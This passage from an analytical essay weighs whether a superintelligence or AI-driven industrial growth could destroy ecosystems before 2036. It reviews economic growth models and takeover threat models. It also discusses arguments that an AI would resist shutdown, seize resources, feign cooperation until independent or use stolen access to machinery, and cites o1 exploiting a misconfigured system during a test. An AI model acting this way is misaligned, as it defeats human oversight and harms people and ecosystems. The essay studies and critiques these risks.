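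Those delays take up much of the near term as defined here. If AI and robots could do all work by the end of 2030, American energy output would double by spring 2035 and quadruple in the second half of 2037. If they could do so only by the end of 2033, energy output would not double before the deadline. But machinery and metals would grow sooner, so some of the industries that use land most heavily would expand before the rest.

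In the third instalment, Binder finds that the economy could eventually double every four to eight months if factories were designed for machines instead of people. These factories wouldn't need offices, and their equipment could be cheap and short-lived, since a machine built to last 30 years would soon be a tiny part of a fast-growing economy. Some old methods would also become attractive again if robots did the work for almost nothing. For example, a 1947 steel mill needed more workers than a modern one but less machinery per tonne of steel.

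### Would materials or energy run out?

Binder concludes that scarce raw materials would not be a hard barrier to growth. Iron and aluminium are plentiful. Copper is more difficult, because the ore that miners use has fallen from about 2% copper in 1900 to about 0.5% today. An economy ten times as large would have to use ore of about 0.15%, and each tonne of copper would take roughly 3.3 times as much mining equipment. But mining is only about 1% of output, so even a large rise in its costs would slow growth only slightly, and aluminium can replace copper in most wiring. (It is less reassuring for landscapes, since a tonne of copper would then require about 670 tonnes of ore, up from 200 now.)

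Oil is the exception, because building the equipment for an economy four times as large would use up most of the remaining oil. An economy without fossil fuels could run on solar panels, batteries and nuclear power, but at present costs it would take closer to two years than one to double.

Physics sets a stricter limit on how far energy use can fall. Making iron from ore means separating it from oxygen, and thermodynamics sets the minimum energy this takes. The best iron and aluminium plants already use only about twice the minimum, so even a superintelligence could not make iron from ore with a tenth of the energy they use.

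It could use far less material, though. Binder sketches a solar power system made of thin plastic film that only has to last a year, whereas ordinary solar panels last about 25. Even with overnight storage and a 1,000-kilometre transmission line, the system would generate as much energy as it took to make in about ten days, or about three if manufacturers used the thermodynamic minimum of energy to produce every material. Today's panels take about a year. After allowing for factories and delays, Binder finds that such a power supply could double no faster than about every 16 days. This limit applies only to energy, and the design relies on a type of solar cell that nobody yet makes at scale. Chips, robots and vehicles need much longer supply chains and could keep growth well below that rate.

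### Queues, permits and missing workers

Builders in 2026 work far more slowly than this. Counting Atoms (2026), a commentator's website, reported in March that customers waited 128 to 144 weeks for electrical transformers and that gas turbine makers had a backlog to 2029. Fortune (2026) reports a Goldman Sachs estimate that the United States will need about 760,000 more power and grid workers by 2030, about 207,000 of them in specialised jobs that take three to four years of training. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Bubble Is Getting Closer to Popping*, worker shortages are the main reason for delays to American construction projects.

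Binder leaves backlogs out of the calculation because they measure the length of the queue, not the time it takes to build a transformer, and the queue would disappear if transformer factories multiplied. That is a fair point about the eventual rate of growth, but the new factories would need transformers too, and capable robots would have to exist before they could replace the missing electricians. Queues therefore matter most in the early years, which determine whether the threat is near-term.

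Small suppliers could also slow physical change. Larger companies depend on small and medium-sized manufacturers for materials and parts. In CUNY's *Silicon Valley sees America's factories as AI's next proving ground* (2026), Brett Conner of the Society of Manufacturing Engineers says these manufacturers are "always lagging" in adopting new technology.

A shortage of one vital component can also go unnoticed within a broad industry category. In the comments on the first instalment, a reader suggests that advanced chips would limit growth because their production is complex and slow to expand. Binder doubts this because chips are a small share of the equipment an automated economy needs, but admits not having investigated the matter in detail. Another reader asks who would buy all the new goods. One reply is that factories could keep expanding without consumers if countries or companies were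 competing for power, as in an arms race.

Permits and public resistance are harder to model. Binder's third instalment assumes that AI would eliminate regulatory delays. But residents can challenge a planned mine or power line in court, and governments can refuse permission however quickly an AI completes the application. Binder answers that a ban would only move the factories to another country, because the profits and military advantages would be so large that some government would accept them. This argument is more convincing for world output than for any particular ecosystem. A government that refuses a mine can still protect the river below it, because the ore can't move to another country.

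### Possible, but how likely?

The economists Jones and Tonetti stress that production depends on its weakest links, so tasks that resist automation can hold back production as well as AI research. In the past, about 2% of the tasks still done by people were automated each year. At that rate, automating half of the remaining tasks would take about 34 years. Their model predicts that growth will eventually explode, but it accelerates so slowly at first that AI adds only 4% to output by 2040 and 19% by 2060.

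Binder calculates that if people still had to do one task in twenty, production could grow twentyfold before workers ran short, because everyone whose job had been automated could do the remaining work. This holds if those people can learn the work and are willing to do it. But the calculation assumes that AI already does the other nineteen tasks, and the 2% figure is a reason to doubt that this will happen soon.

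The dispute is therefore mostly about whether and when full automation will come. Binder accepts that economists who forecast slow growth may be right, but argues that they are really predicting that AI won't automate everything. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of the arguments, defines explosive growth as a year in which world output exceeds its previous peak by more than 30%. It concludes that high confidence in that outcome is unwarranted, partly because the prediction applies economic models far outside the conditions in which anyone has seen them work.

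The person who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), a podcast episode with Binder, on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but provide very little evidence of how likely it is. That seems right, because the tables give a speed for an economy in which machines can do everything, and no such economy exists. Binder also calls a few years of slow adoption a "rounding error", given that AGI might arrive in 2030 or in 2050. But a delay of a few years could determine the answer to a question about the next ten years.

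### Robots in 2026

Binder argues that the mechanical parts of robots are no longer the main obstacle. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century, and people have used remote-controlled arms to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s. The Chinese company Unitree sells a child-sized humanoid for about $13,500. Robots lacked a controller that could see and cope with the unexpected. In August, Binder wrote that the best systems could fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes.

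Carmakers including Mercedes-Benz have tested humanoid robots in their factories, but a fully automated factory would need extremely reliable ones. A robot that packed car parts correctly 96% of the time would fail about 40 times in every 1,000 parts, and someone would have to fix the mistakes.

General-purpose AI models can also control machines. According to Binder, large language models now run robot arms, fly drones and program robot dogs. A factory robot would also have to deal with worn joints, dirt and people walking past, but these uses are still evidence for Binder's view that progress in general AI carries over to robots.

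Robots are also still scarce. Davidson and Hadshar estimated in 2025 that manufacturers had produced fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots in total. If the total doubled every year from 100,000, it would reach about 100 million after ten years, or one for every 80 people. Growth could be faster at first if car factories switched to making robots. Binder's model reaches tens of millions of robots within a few years of full automation.

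### Using the machines and people already here

An AI could change the physical world without a breakthrough in robotics if people worked for it or its owners. It could plan a company's operations, place orders and hire contractors, much as managers do now by phone and computer. Software also runs a good deal of industrial equipment already, which an AI could control with legitimate or stolen access. These routes could take weeks or months instead of years.

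The existing stock of machines limits how much an AI could do this way. Binder's figures imply that American construction equipment works about 40 hours a week and mining equipment about 46, out of a possible 168. Running all of it nonstop would raise its output roughly fourfold at most, and only if there were enough crews, fuel and spare parts. A fourfold increase would still drastically change the land around a mine, but it is far less than the thousandfold growth that ten annual doublings would bring.

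An AI that relied on existing machinery would also depend on human cooperation. Drivers and mechanics can refuse to work, suppliers can cut off fuel, and owners can switch machines off by hand. But they would first have to recognise the danger, and they would be less likely to object if the orders looked like ordinary business.

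## Why would a superintelligence destroy ecosystems, and why might it spare them?

Companies already drain marshes and clear forests, usually without any ill will towards the animals that live there, and a superintelligence wouldn't need ill will either. It could damage ecosystems while pursuing its own goals, or while faithfully serving people who want more beef, copper or electricity. Some theorists also argue that self-maintaining machines would gradually crowd out life even if nobody intended it. These arguments rest on different assumptions, and an AI that was safe in one respect could still be dangerous in another.

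### Harmless goals, harmful means

*AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009) argues that even a robot whose only goal is to play chess would, if sufficiently powerful, resist anyone who tried to switch it off, because it can't play chess while it is off. It would also copy itself onto other machines and take resources, since almost any goal is easier to achieve with more space, time, energy and matter. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007), the paper behind the talk, calls such tendencies "drives" and predicts them in any sufficiently advanced AI unless its designers explicitly counteract them.

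In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) divided the argument into two theses. The orthogonality thesis holds that an agent's intelligence places almost no limit, in principle, on what its final goals could be. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. For example, a superintelligence could care only about counting the grains of sand on an island. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that some intermediate aims would help an agent achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents would probably pursue them. These aims include survival, resources, better technology and keeping one's final goals unchanged. If both theses are right, a superintelligence would not necessarily care about forests, and it would probably want the land they grow on as a resource.

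In *Would "artificial superintelligence" lead to the end of life on Earth?*, the philosopher Émile Torres (2022) called superintelligence an environmental risk and warned that an AI told to solve the Riemann hypothesis might turn the planet into a giant computer. But a task with an end point gives an AI less reason to keep gathering resources than an open-ended goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible.

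In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow raises a more general objection, which is that something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. A billion dollars would help most people get what they want, but few try to become billionaires, because it would take too much time and they would probably fail. Similarly, an AI whose only goal was to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible would delay the delivery if it stopped to hoard resources.

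To test the thesis, Gallow imagines choosing a superintelligence's desires at random and asks whether it would favour particular kinds of action. If it has n options and no bias, each has a 1/n chance of being chosen, so an action is "convergent" in a weak sense if its chance is higher than that. Gallow finds a bias towards choices that leave less to luck, keep the AI's desires unchanged and leave more options open later, but no general bias towards survival or resources.

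Critics reply that Gallow's models contain nothing much like acquiring resources, which is useful because it puts an agent in a better position for later decisions. Developers also train AI to complete long and difficult projects rather than choosing its goals at random, and more resources usually help with such projects. Instrumental convergence is therefore a decent reason to expect an AI with large, open-ended goals to want land, energy and minerals, but it doesn't help us estimate how likely an AI is to have such goals.

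### The claim that all life would die

Yudkowsky took the argument much further in TIME in March 2023. If somebody built a too-powerful AI under present conditions, he wrote, he expected every human and "all biological life on Earth" to die shortly afterwards. His argument needs roughly these premises:

1. Somebody builds an AI far more intelligent than people, using methods like today's.
2. Nobody knows how to make such an AI care about people or other sentient life, so it doesn't.
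3. The AI finds a way to act outside its computers.
4. People can't stop it.
5. Living things, or the land, matter and energy they depend on, are useful for whatever the AI wants.
6. The AI uses them up quickly and completely.

To support the third premise, Yudkowsky suggests that an AI could email DNA sequences to laboratories that make proteins to order, then use the proteins to create artificial life or build machines molecule by molecule. The word "shortly" depends heavily on a shortcut like this. Without one, the AI would have to expand through mines and factories, which would probably take years. But molecular machines are the least certain part of any forecast about industrial growth.

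"All" is also a much stronger claim than a threat to ecosystems requires. Bacteria live in rock kilometres below the surface, and killing them all would take something close to heating or dismantling the Earth's crust. A superintelligence could ruin every rainforest and coral reef and leave most of those bacteria alive.

Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), defends the fifth premise in *But why would the AI kill us?*. He recalls that burning a square metre of the living world releases about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight on the same area. An indifferent AI could take this energy as well as the Sun's. If it surrounded the Sun with collectors (a Dyson sphere), any life it hadn't already burned would freeze. It would also have a reason to get rid of people, who might build a rival superintelligence.

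By Soares's own figure, though, living matter is a poor source of energy. Burning a forest would release about as much energy as the sunlight that falls on it in ten days, while the cleared ground would receive about 365 times that much over the next decade. An AI would therefore have much more reason to want the land than the trees. The worry about rivals doesn't apply to wild species, since they will never build computers.

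### Would an AI need us, or anything else alive?

Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, AI researchers from Google and Canadian universities, argued in Noema magazine that extinction by a rogue AI was very unlikely. They say that one species drives another extinct by competing with it for resources, by hunting or overconsuming it, or by changing its environment. They argue that none of these applies to present-day AI, because people supply its energy, materials and chips, it can't physically hunt anyone, and people control its effect on the climate. In their view, a superintelligence would presumably recognize that it needed people, much as people need plants for oxygen. They therefore expect mutualism, a relationship that benefits both sides, rather than competition.

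They accept that an AI might decide it no longer needed people if machines took over everything from mining and shipping to chipmaking, but they expect that to take a long time and give people many chances to intervene. A published reply accepts that AI depends on people but argues that this is temporary. Governments have economic and military reasons to let AI run more of their infrastructure, and an AI that planned ahead could appear cooperative until it no longer needed anyone. But even if robots could do all physical work by the early 2030s, AI would need human workers for much of the decade to 2036.

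This dependence gives an AI a reason to keep people alive, but it does little to protect forests. An AI that relied on human industry would want mines and power stations to keep running, and probably want more of them. Richards and colleagues also give an example from the Late Devonian that makes their argument less comforting. More than 350 million years ago, the spread of plants changed the atmosphere and may have helped wipe out three-quarters of all species. If plants could do that without intelligence, machines could do serious damage without competing with animals or hunting them.

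Still, conflict is only one way species live together. In Ethiopia, gelada monkeys let wolves roam near their young, perhaps because the wolves deter other predators and find rodents more easily among the monkeys. People look after bees, which pollinate crops, and mostly avoid jellyfish. Many species matter too little to people for either cooperation or conflict. This indifference has been fairly safe for plankton but disastrous for many rainforest species, because people wanted the land they lived on.

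Mutualism would require an AI to need something that wild species provide. Machines don't eat pollinated crops, and they corrode in oxygen. An AI might value the genetic information in wild species, but it could copy and store that information. An AI that wanted people to survive would have to maintain their food supply, which would protect some pollinators and soils but not wild ecosystems in general.

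### What would it cost to spare the Earth?

Once machines could maintain themselves, an AI would need some other reason to leave the Earth alone. Some people find one in the size of the solar system. The Earth blocks a disc of sunlight about 6.4 million metres in radius, and at this distance the Sun's light has spread over a sphere about 150 billion metres in radius. The Earth's share is therefore

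π × (6.4 × 10⁶)² ÷ (4π × (1.5 × 10¹¹)²) ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

or less than half a billionth. An AI that collected the rest of the Sun's energy would hardly notice the loss.

Yudkowsky replied in MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little* (2024) that an AI would not give up even a tiny amount of sunlight unless it wanted something that the sunlight would support. He compared the AI to the billionaire Bernard Arnault, who won't send you $77 merely because he can afford to. That $77 is about the same fraction of Arnault's $170 billion fortune as Earth's share of the Sun's light.

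Yudkowsky also rejects the idea that people could buy the sunlight through trade. The law of comparative advantage says that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. In his example, trading hot dogs and buns saves one country an hour of work and the other five. But the law applies only if both countries go on existing. It doesn't show that the Earth could produce anything worth more to an AI than what the AI could make with the same sunlight. After cars arrived, a horse's work was often worth less than its hay. An ecosystem such as a marsh is in an even weaker position than people, because it can't trade at all.

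An AI's goals might instead require only a small amount of energy. Yudkowsky thinks companies would replace such an AI with a more ambitious one that earned them more. He adds that training AI on hard problems makes it persistent. In a 2024 security test, OpenAI's o1 model had to break into a program that had failed to start. The model found a misconfigured control system, used it to start a new copy of the program, and had the copy output the answer. This shows persistence within a task, but doesn't suggest that the model had any goals after the task ended.

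Christiano accepts that an AI needs some reason to spare people, but argues in reply to *But why would the AI kill us?* that a very slight one would be enough. He guesses that killing everyone would gain an AI between a trillionth and a billionth of its resources. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on preserving the environment, or on honouring gods most of the world doesn't believe in. Christiano doubts that anyone can be confident that an AI would care less than that about the civilisation that created it. He therefore puts the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people closer to 50% than 99%.

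Soares disagrees, because he thinks making an AI care slightly about people would be almost as hard as making it care about them a lot. An AI that cared slightly about something like people might also prefer an imitation that took fewer resources or was more convenient.

Ryan Greenblatt reaches similar odds to Christiano's in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. If AI systems with unintended goals took over, Greenblatt would expect about half of all people to die on average, with a 25% chance of human extinction, mostly from fast industrial growth. He thinks there is about an 85% chance that the AI would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive, and about a 70% chance that such a motive would both exist and be enough. The AI might care about people itself, or hope for a reward from others who do, such as aliens it might meet later. A reader who found the reasoning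 sensible put the chance of even a little concern at no more than 10–15%. These are all judgments about minds that nobody has observed, so the disagreement is more informative than any single estimate.

### Do the reasons extend to wild species?

An AI that cared slightly about people might still not protect other species. Redwood Research describes an AI that keeps people alive in a shelter while it boils the oceans and destroys the biosphere. Preserving the Earth would take more resources than preserving its people, because the AI would have to avoid catastrophic environmental damage as its industry grew. Greenblatt still estimates that preserving the Earth would take less than a billionth of the AI's eventual resources.

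An AI could also value nature for its own sake, since models learn from a lot of writing by people who love wild places. In his reply to Christiano, however, Soares remarks that people who decided to preserve the environment might also change it deeply, for example to end wild animals' suffering. An AI with similar values might keep a forest but remove its predators and parasites, which would make it a different ecosystem.

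The argument that an AI would give up little by sparing the Earth is also weakest in the near term. The billionth is a share of everything an AI might eventually obtain in space, but in its first years nearly all its mines, factories and power stations would be on Earth. Greenblatt and Christiano both make exceptions for an AI that is impatient or is competing with other AIs. An AI without rivals would lose little in the long run from a delay of a few days, but if a rival got ahead in that time, it could lose a large share of everything it might have obtained.

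Human experience also suggests that slight concern for wildlife is not enough to protect it when land is scarce. People spend far more than a trillionth of their income on conservation, yet livestock now far outweigh wild mammals. The people who destroyed wild mammals' habitats needed the land to live on, and an AI might need it too for its first few years.

An AI fighting for control might kill people because they could switch it off, but it would have no such reason to kill wild animals. If a takeover killed many people and no industrial growth followed, some habitats might recover. However, Greenblatt expects growth to follow if even some of the AIs in power wanted it, unless the others agreed to prevent it or fought them.

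### An AI that does what people ask

All of these arguments concern an AI with goals its makers didn't intend. Alignment research tries to prevent that by giving AI systems the goals people want them to have. Bostrom points out that if designers can give an AI a particular goal, we can predict that it will pursue that goal, and more resourcefully the more intelligent it is. So if alignment succeeds and the owner of a cattle company asks for more pasture, an obedient superintelligence might find the cheapest forest to clear and the quickest way to get permission.

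This is different from the literal-minded obedience that Torres describes, in which an AI told to bring about world peace launches every nuclear weapon so that nobody is left to fight. Nobody who asks for peace wants that, and an AI that understood its instructions would know it. The rancher does want the pasture, so an AI that understood the request better would still clear the forest.

An obedient AI protects ecosystems only as far as its users value them, or as far as the law makes those users behave as if they did. Very few people want to destroy a forest, but they do want beef, furniture or cheap electricity, and each order does so little damage that neither the customer nor the AI need regard it as harmful. Obedience could also help ecosystems, for instance if a government asked an AI to restore a river or to grow the same crops on half the land. The result would depend on who gave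 the most orders and had the most money to carry them out, and people who expect to profit from a mine can usually outspend those who want to preserve the valley.

It is hard to predict what people would want if they had far more power. In the discussion of *On Eating the Sun*, people debate whether humanity would dismantle the Sun for its resources even if humans stayed in control. One participant thinks it probably wouldn't, because under any roughly democratic system most people would want to keep living on Earth in their physical bodies. If so, wild species would keep their sunlight and probably a breathable atmosphere. But people can live comfortably on a planet with far fewer peat bogs, so this preference wouldn't protect every ecosystem.

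### Machines that drift towards growth

The theorist Forrest Landry thinks life would eventually lose to self-maintaining machines whatever their original goals were. Landry's theory, which Remmelt Ellen has developed and promoted, is called substrate-needs convergence. A substrate is the material that something is made of, which for machines is largely silicon and metal and for living things is carbon compounds. Will Petillo summarises the theory in *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, without saying whether it is true. It has nine steps:

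1. No system, however intelligent, can sense, predict and control everything that its actions affect.
2. Machinery that repairs, upgrades or copies itself therefore has effects that it can't foresee.
3. Some of those effects make parts of the system seek growth more than the system intended.
4. Selection favours the parts that seek growth, because they last longer and spread further.
5. To protect its original goals against selection, the system would need more control than any system can have.
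6. Over time, growth-seeking parts and goals replace the others.
7. Machines and living things need incompatible physical conditions.
8. Self-sustaining machines have a competitive advantage over living things.
9. Machines therefore eventually destroy all life as a side effect of their growth.

The first two steps are hard to dispute, since even a superintelligence would have imperfect sensors and simplified models of the world. Petillo illustrates the next two with cancer. The immune system destroys most cells that begin to multiply out of control, but a few evade it and spread. If a slight change in a factory's control software led it to order more copies of itself, more factories would run that version, even if nobody had wanted them.

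Supporters and critics agree that the argument depends most on the fifth step, which Petillo doesn't try to prove. He suggests that some systems are predictable because small disturbances cancel out, as the movements of molecules do in a container of gas. In others, such as three bodies orbiting one another, small errors grow until prediction fails. The theory assumes that an AI running a world economy would face the second kind of system.

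One critic replies that people already operate complicated systems with very low failure rates, using backups and spare capacity to stop small errors from building up. A superintelligence should be better at this. Defenders answer that backups work well in aircraft because the software rarely changes, whereas a machine economy that learns would change all the time. They also mention the Boeing aircraft that lost a door panel in flight, even though two earlier crashes had led to tighter controls. But the theory requires failures to accumulate faster than anyone can repair them, and after that accident airlines inspected other aircraft of the same model and tightened the loose bolts they found.

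Instrumental convergence also counts against the fifth step. Omohundro and Bostrom expect an AI to protect its goals from change, and software can keep exact copies of its goals and check later versions against them. A cell has no such record of what the body needs. Such checks might still miss changes in how the machinery behaves as a whole, but Petillo's summary doesn't prove that they must.

An AI could also shut itself down if it cared about living things and realised that it would slowly become dangerous to them. Defenders reply that this assumes the AI still cares by the time it finds out, and has no other goal that it values more. That is a fair reply, but the more slowly the AI changes, the more chances it and everyone else have to notice.

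The seventh step concludes too quickly that if an industrial process is deadly to life, life cannot survive near it. Making silicon wafers requires temperatures and chemicals that would kill a person, but a chip factory contains them, and birds can nest outside its fence. Barriers and protected areas could therefore keep machines and ecosystems apart. Petillo answers that selection would act on every part of the system all the time, so sceptics have to explain why machines would never spread into the last protected places. He adds that people have a reason to stop before they ruin the living world, because they depend on it, but machines would have no such reason.

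Machines could also expand into the rest of the solar system, where sunlight and minerals are abundant. That might reduce demand for the Earth's resources for a long time. Defenders of the theory expect that in a large enough population of machines, some would eventually come back for those resources. This is a plausible worry about the distant future, but the outcome would then depend on how well the remaining machines could defend the Earth, which the theory doesn't settle.

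Its supporters describe a slow process in any case. *Substrate Needs Convergence*, the introduction to a series of essays on the theory, says that AI would change gradually and make the Earth uninhabitable for life over the long term. Landry has estimated that extinction across whole ecosystems would take less than 500 years. Machines could evolve much faster than animals, because they could replace their parts within days or months and copy useful software almost instantly. But the process can't begin until machines can maintain and reproduce themselves without people, which they can't yet do. Selection would then need many rounds of copying to change them. So although the theory gives some reason to worry about the centuries after superintelligence, it gives very little reason to expect a sudden collapse before 2036.

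## How would ecosystems be damaged, and how quickly?

Industry can take an ecosystem's land, poison its water, change its climate or heat the planet directly, and an engineered organism could do harm with hardly any industry. These processes run at very different speeds. A crew with bulldozers can clear a small wood in a day, while machines might take centuries to make the Earth unfit for life through gradual environmental change. The threat before 2036 therefore depends partly on which of these processes AI would drive.

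### Land

Building on a habitat destroys it immediately, so this kind of damage keeps pace with construction. In an economy of self-multiplying machines, solar power could take more land than anything else. Suppose a solar farm delivers an average of 10 watts per square metre of ground, allowing for nights, clouds and gaps between panels. Humanity uses energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts (a terawatt is a trillion watts), so supplying all of it this way would take 2 million square kilometres, about the area of Mexico. The area then doubles whenever energy use does:

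| Doublings of energy use | Energy use (terawatts) | Solar farms (million km²) | Share of the world's land |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 2 | 1% |
| 3 | 160 | 16 | 11% |
| 5 | 640 | 64 | 43% |
| 6 | 1,280 | 128 | 86% |

Panels twice as efficient would delay this by only one doubling. Builders could also put panels on roofs and at sea. They would probably start with deserts, which have their own ecosystems.

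*AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) simulates a world in which AI's energy demand grows by 15% a year and all other demand by 2%. In the simulation, solar panels cover the land by about 2100. That is far outside the near term as defined here, but annual doubling would get most of the way to that point in six years.

### Mining and pollution

Mines cover much less ground than solar farms would, but they can harm rivers a long way downstream. Many copper ores contain sulphur compounds that form acid when air and rain reach them. If copper use rose tenfold and ores became as poor as Binder calculates for an economy of that size, miners would have to dig up and crush about 33 times as much ore as now, most of which would become waste.

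*The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered* (Naudé, 2026) cites an estimate that the world uses more than 90 billion tonnes of materials a year and would have to cut this to 50 billion to stay within the planet's ecological limits. Three doublings would take annual use above 700 billion tonnes. Lighter machines and better recycling could greatly reduce that figure, but they would have to improve as quickly as industry grew just to keep the damage at its present level.

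Pollution can quickly harm small populations. *Multivariate signals of population collapse in a high‐throughput ecological experiment* notes that polluted water or overfishing can bring fish populations close to extinction, and that one season of abnormal weather can greatly reduce a butterfly population. Reptiles have declined within one or two decades after people changed land use or introduced foreign species.

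### Greenhouse gases

Carbon dioxide in the air has risen by about 140 parts per million in 170 years, 40 to 100 times as fast as it rose naturally at the ends of ice ages, according to *Uncooling the planet*. An industrial explosion that ran on fossil fuels could raise it much faster still. If energy use doubled every year for six years with today's mix of fuels, the world would use as much energy in those six years as it now uses in about 90. This would release roughly 3.5 trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide, enough to warm the planet by about another 1.5 °C.

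There is enough coal for this to happen. Nachtrieb and Smith's figures imply that the coal in the ground holds more than 900 times the energy the world uses in a year, although opening mines fast enough would be difficult. Naudé cites research suggesting that burning all fossil fuels would raise carbon dioxide from 425 to about 2,000 parts per million and warm the planet by 4 to 10 °C.

A machine economy might run on solar or nuclear power because it was cheaper or quicker to build. But carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries, so even a short period of growth powered by fossil fuels would keep affecting ecosystems long after the machines had switched to cleaner power.

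### Waste heat

Nearly all the energy that machines use eventually turns into heat, whether it powers a furnace or a chip. This waste heat has little effect on the global climate today. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) puts it at about 0.04 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface, compared with 2.7 for the greenhouse effect that people have added.

Growth in energy use could change that. The Earth absorbs about 122,000 terawatts of sunlight. One per cent of this is 1,220 terawatts, or 61 times what humanity uses now. Energy use would reach that level after about six doublings, which would take six years if it doubled annually and a little over 200 years if it grew by 2% a year.

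A planet sheds extra heat by getting warmer and radiating more. The power it radiates rises with the fourth power of its temperature, measured from absolute zero, so the Earth needs to become only about 0.25% warmer to radiate 1% more. Seen from space, it radiates like an object at 255 kelvin (−18 °C), which gives:

255 × (1.01^(1/4) − 1) ≈ 0.6 °C

Climate feedbacks would add to this. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps heat, and melting ice uncovers darker land and sea that absorb more sunlight. If these feedbacks were as strong as climate scientists expect them to be for warming caused by carbon dioxide, the eventual warming would be nearly 2 °C.

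Solar power on Earth adds much less heat than other sources, because the ground would have absorbed most of that sunlight anyway. A panel warms the planet only by being darker than the surface it covers. Balbi and Lingam calculate that perfectly black, perfectly efficient panels would add heat equal to 30% of the power they supplied, if the Earth would otherwise have reflected 30% of the light. Real panels waste most of the sunlight they absorb, so the heat they add depends on the site. They add little on dark soil, but a present-day panel on pale desert sand may add slightly more heat than it supplies in electricity.

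All the heat from fission and fusion is added to the Earth's environment, because the energy would otherwise have stayed in atoms. Today's nuclear power stations release about three units of heat for every unit of electricity. Power beamed down from orbit also adds heat, since it comes from sunlight that would have missed the Earth. Running the computers in orbit would avoid this, because they would shed their heat into space. On the ground, though, an AI's owners would have to trade the habitat lost to solar power against the warming of habitats by nuclear power.

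The six years also begin only once AI and robots can do all the physical work, so that industry can reproduce itself. Forethought estimates roughly one doubling a year after that point. If that point came at the end of 2030, six annual doublings would finish at the end of 2036, the edge of the near term. In Binder's slower model, energy output takes more than six years to double twice.

### How the heat forecasts depend on growth

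Balbi and Lingam, who study the conditions for life on planets, asked how long any technological civilisation could keep growing on a single world. They used two temperature thresholds. The lower one, 6 °C of warming, comes from a modelling study in which species that depend on one another disappear together. Earlier researchers had used 12 °C, at which heat stress could make large regions uninhabitable for placental mammals, including people. Balbi and Lingam think 12 °C may be too high because it ignores how species depend on one another. At their upper threshold, about 42 °C, the planet could start to lose its water to space.

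The table applies their formula to all three figures, starting from present energy use, and adds the boiling point of water, which Naudé uses. (The formula starts from the average surface temperature of 15 °C, so it gives slightly more warming than the calculation above.)

| Warming from waste heat alone | Energy use compared with today | Time at 2% growth | Time at annual doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
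| 6 °C | 520 times | 320 years | 9 years |
| 12 °C | 1,100 times | 350 years | 10 years |
| 42 °C | 4,400 times | 420 years | 12 years |
| 85 °C (to 100 °C) | 11,000 times | 470 years | 13 years |

Balbi and Lingam conclude that a civilisation whose energy use grows by about 1% a year makes its planet uninhabitable within 1,000 years of the start of industrial growth. Ours started around 1800, so at 1% a year we would reach the 6 °C threshold about 630 years from now. Machines that released only a tenth as much heat would only delay this, because three or four more doublings of energy use would cancel the benefit. The conclusion assumes that growth never stops or moves into space, though they discuss both possibilities. They show that energy use can't grow exponentially on Earth forever, but not how fast it will grow after superintelligence.

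The economist Naudé supposes that superintelligence raises economic growth to 35% a year and concludes that the oceans would boil about 26 years after its invention. He multiplies 35% by a correlation of 0.9 between economic growth and energy use, which gives 31.5%, but then mistakenly divides by 35%. Using 31.5% gives 30 years. The multiplication is also doubtful, because a correlation measures how closely two quantities move together, and he needs to know how much extra energy each extra unit of output takes.

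At the power Naudé calculates, heating all the seawater on Earth to boiling point would take more than 60 years, unless energy use kept growing. Ecosystems would be harmed much earlier. At 31.5% growth a year, waste heat would reach 1% of absorbed sunlight after 13 years and the 6 °C threshold after about 20. If superintelligence arrived in 2028, that would mean 2041 and 2048. Waste heat is therefore not a near-term threat, even if growth were more than ten times as fast as today's for decades.

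Nachtrieb and Smith calculate that temperatures would reach 100 °C in 67 years if all energy use grew by 15% a year, the recent rate for data centres. But AI uses only a small share of the world's electricity. If only AI's energy use grew at that rate, reaching 100 °C would take about a century.

Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, argue that heat will limit AI in the coming decades more than data or money will. They expect AI to save energy at first, for example by finding better routes for cargo ships, and later to use more than it saves as it expands production. Their diagram puts the danger point where AI manages ten times as much production as people do now, but they chose that number only as an example. They give neither a growth rate nor a value for the heat limit, so readers can't calculate a date from their argument.

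*The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) warns of ecological collapse within 6.5 years. The world is about 0.3 °C short of 1.5 °C of warming, and Zhu and Zhu calculate that closing the gap takes 1.42 × 10²³ joules. The Earth is gaining about 2.19 × 10²² joules a year, and at that rate the gap would close in 6.5 years.

Almost all of that gain comes from greenhouse gases, as they acknowledge. Humanity's waste heat equals only about 3% of it, so closing every data centre would hardly change the countdown. They suggest that uncontrolled growth in AI could shorten the countdown to four or five years. Even for five years, AI would have to release an average of about 200 terawatts over that period, ten times humanity's entire energy use. By their figures, the oceans slow warming so much that even 1,220 terawatts would at first warm the planet by only about 0.08 °C a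 year.

### Organisms that spread by themselves

An engineered organism could spread without mines, power stations or robots, because it would copy itself using materials it found in the wild. The best-known warning is about mirror life. Mirror bacteria would be built from mirror images of the molecules in existing life, as a left glove mirrors a right one. Adamala and 37 colleagues warned in *Science* in December 2024 that the immune systems of people, animals and plants might not recognise such bacteria, and that natural predators might not control them. The bacteria could then spread through many ecosystems and do irreversible harm. The scientists thought that mirror bacteria were at least a decade away and called on researchers not to create them.

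A superintelligence might shorten that decade, but Luuk's objection is strong in biology because researchers have to wait for experiments. How such an organism would behave in the wild is also uncertain. Existing diseases show that the danger is plausible. A fungus that spread around the world, partly through the trade in amphibians, has contributed to declines in about 500 species over roughly half a century. Someone who released an organism to harm people could devastate wildlife without intending to. This route depends least on industrial growth, and its timing is the hardest to predict.

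### How long a collapse takes

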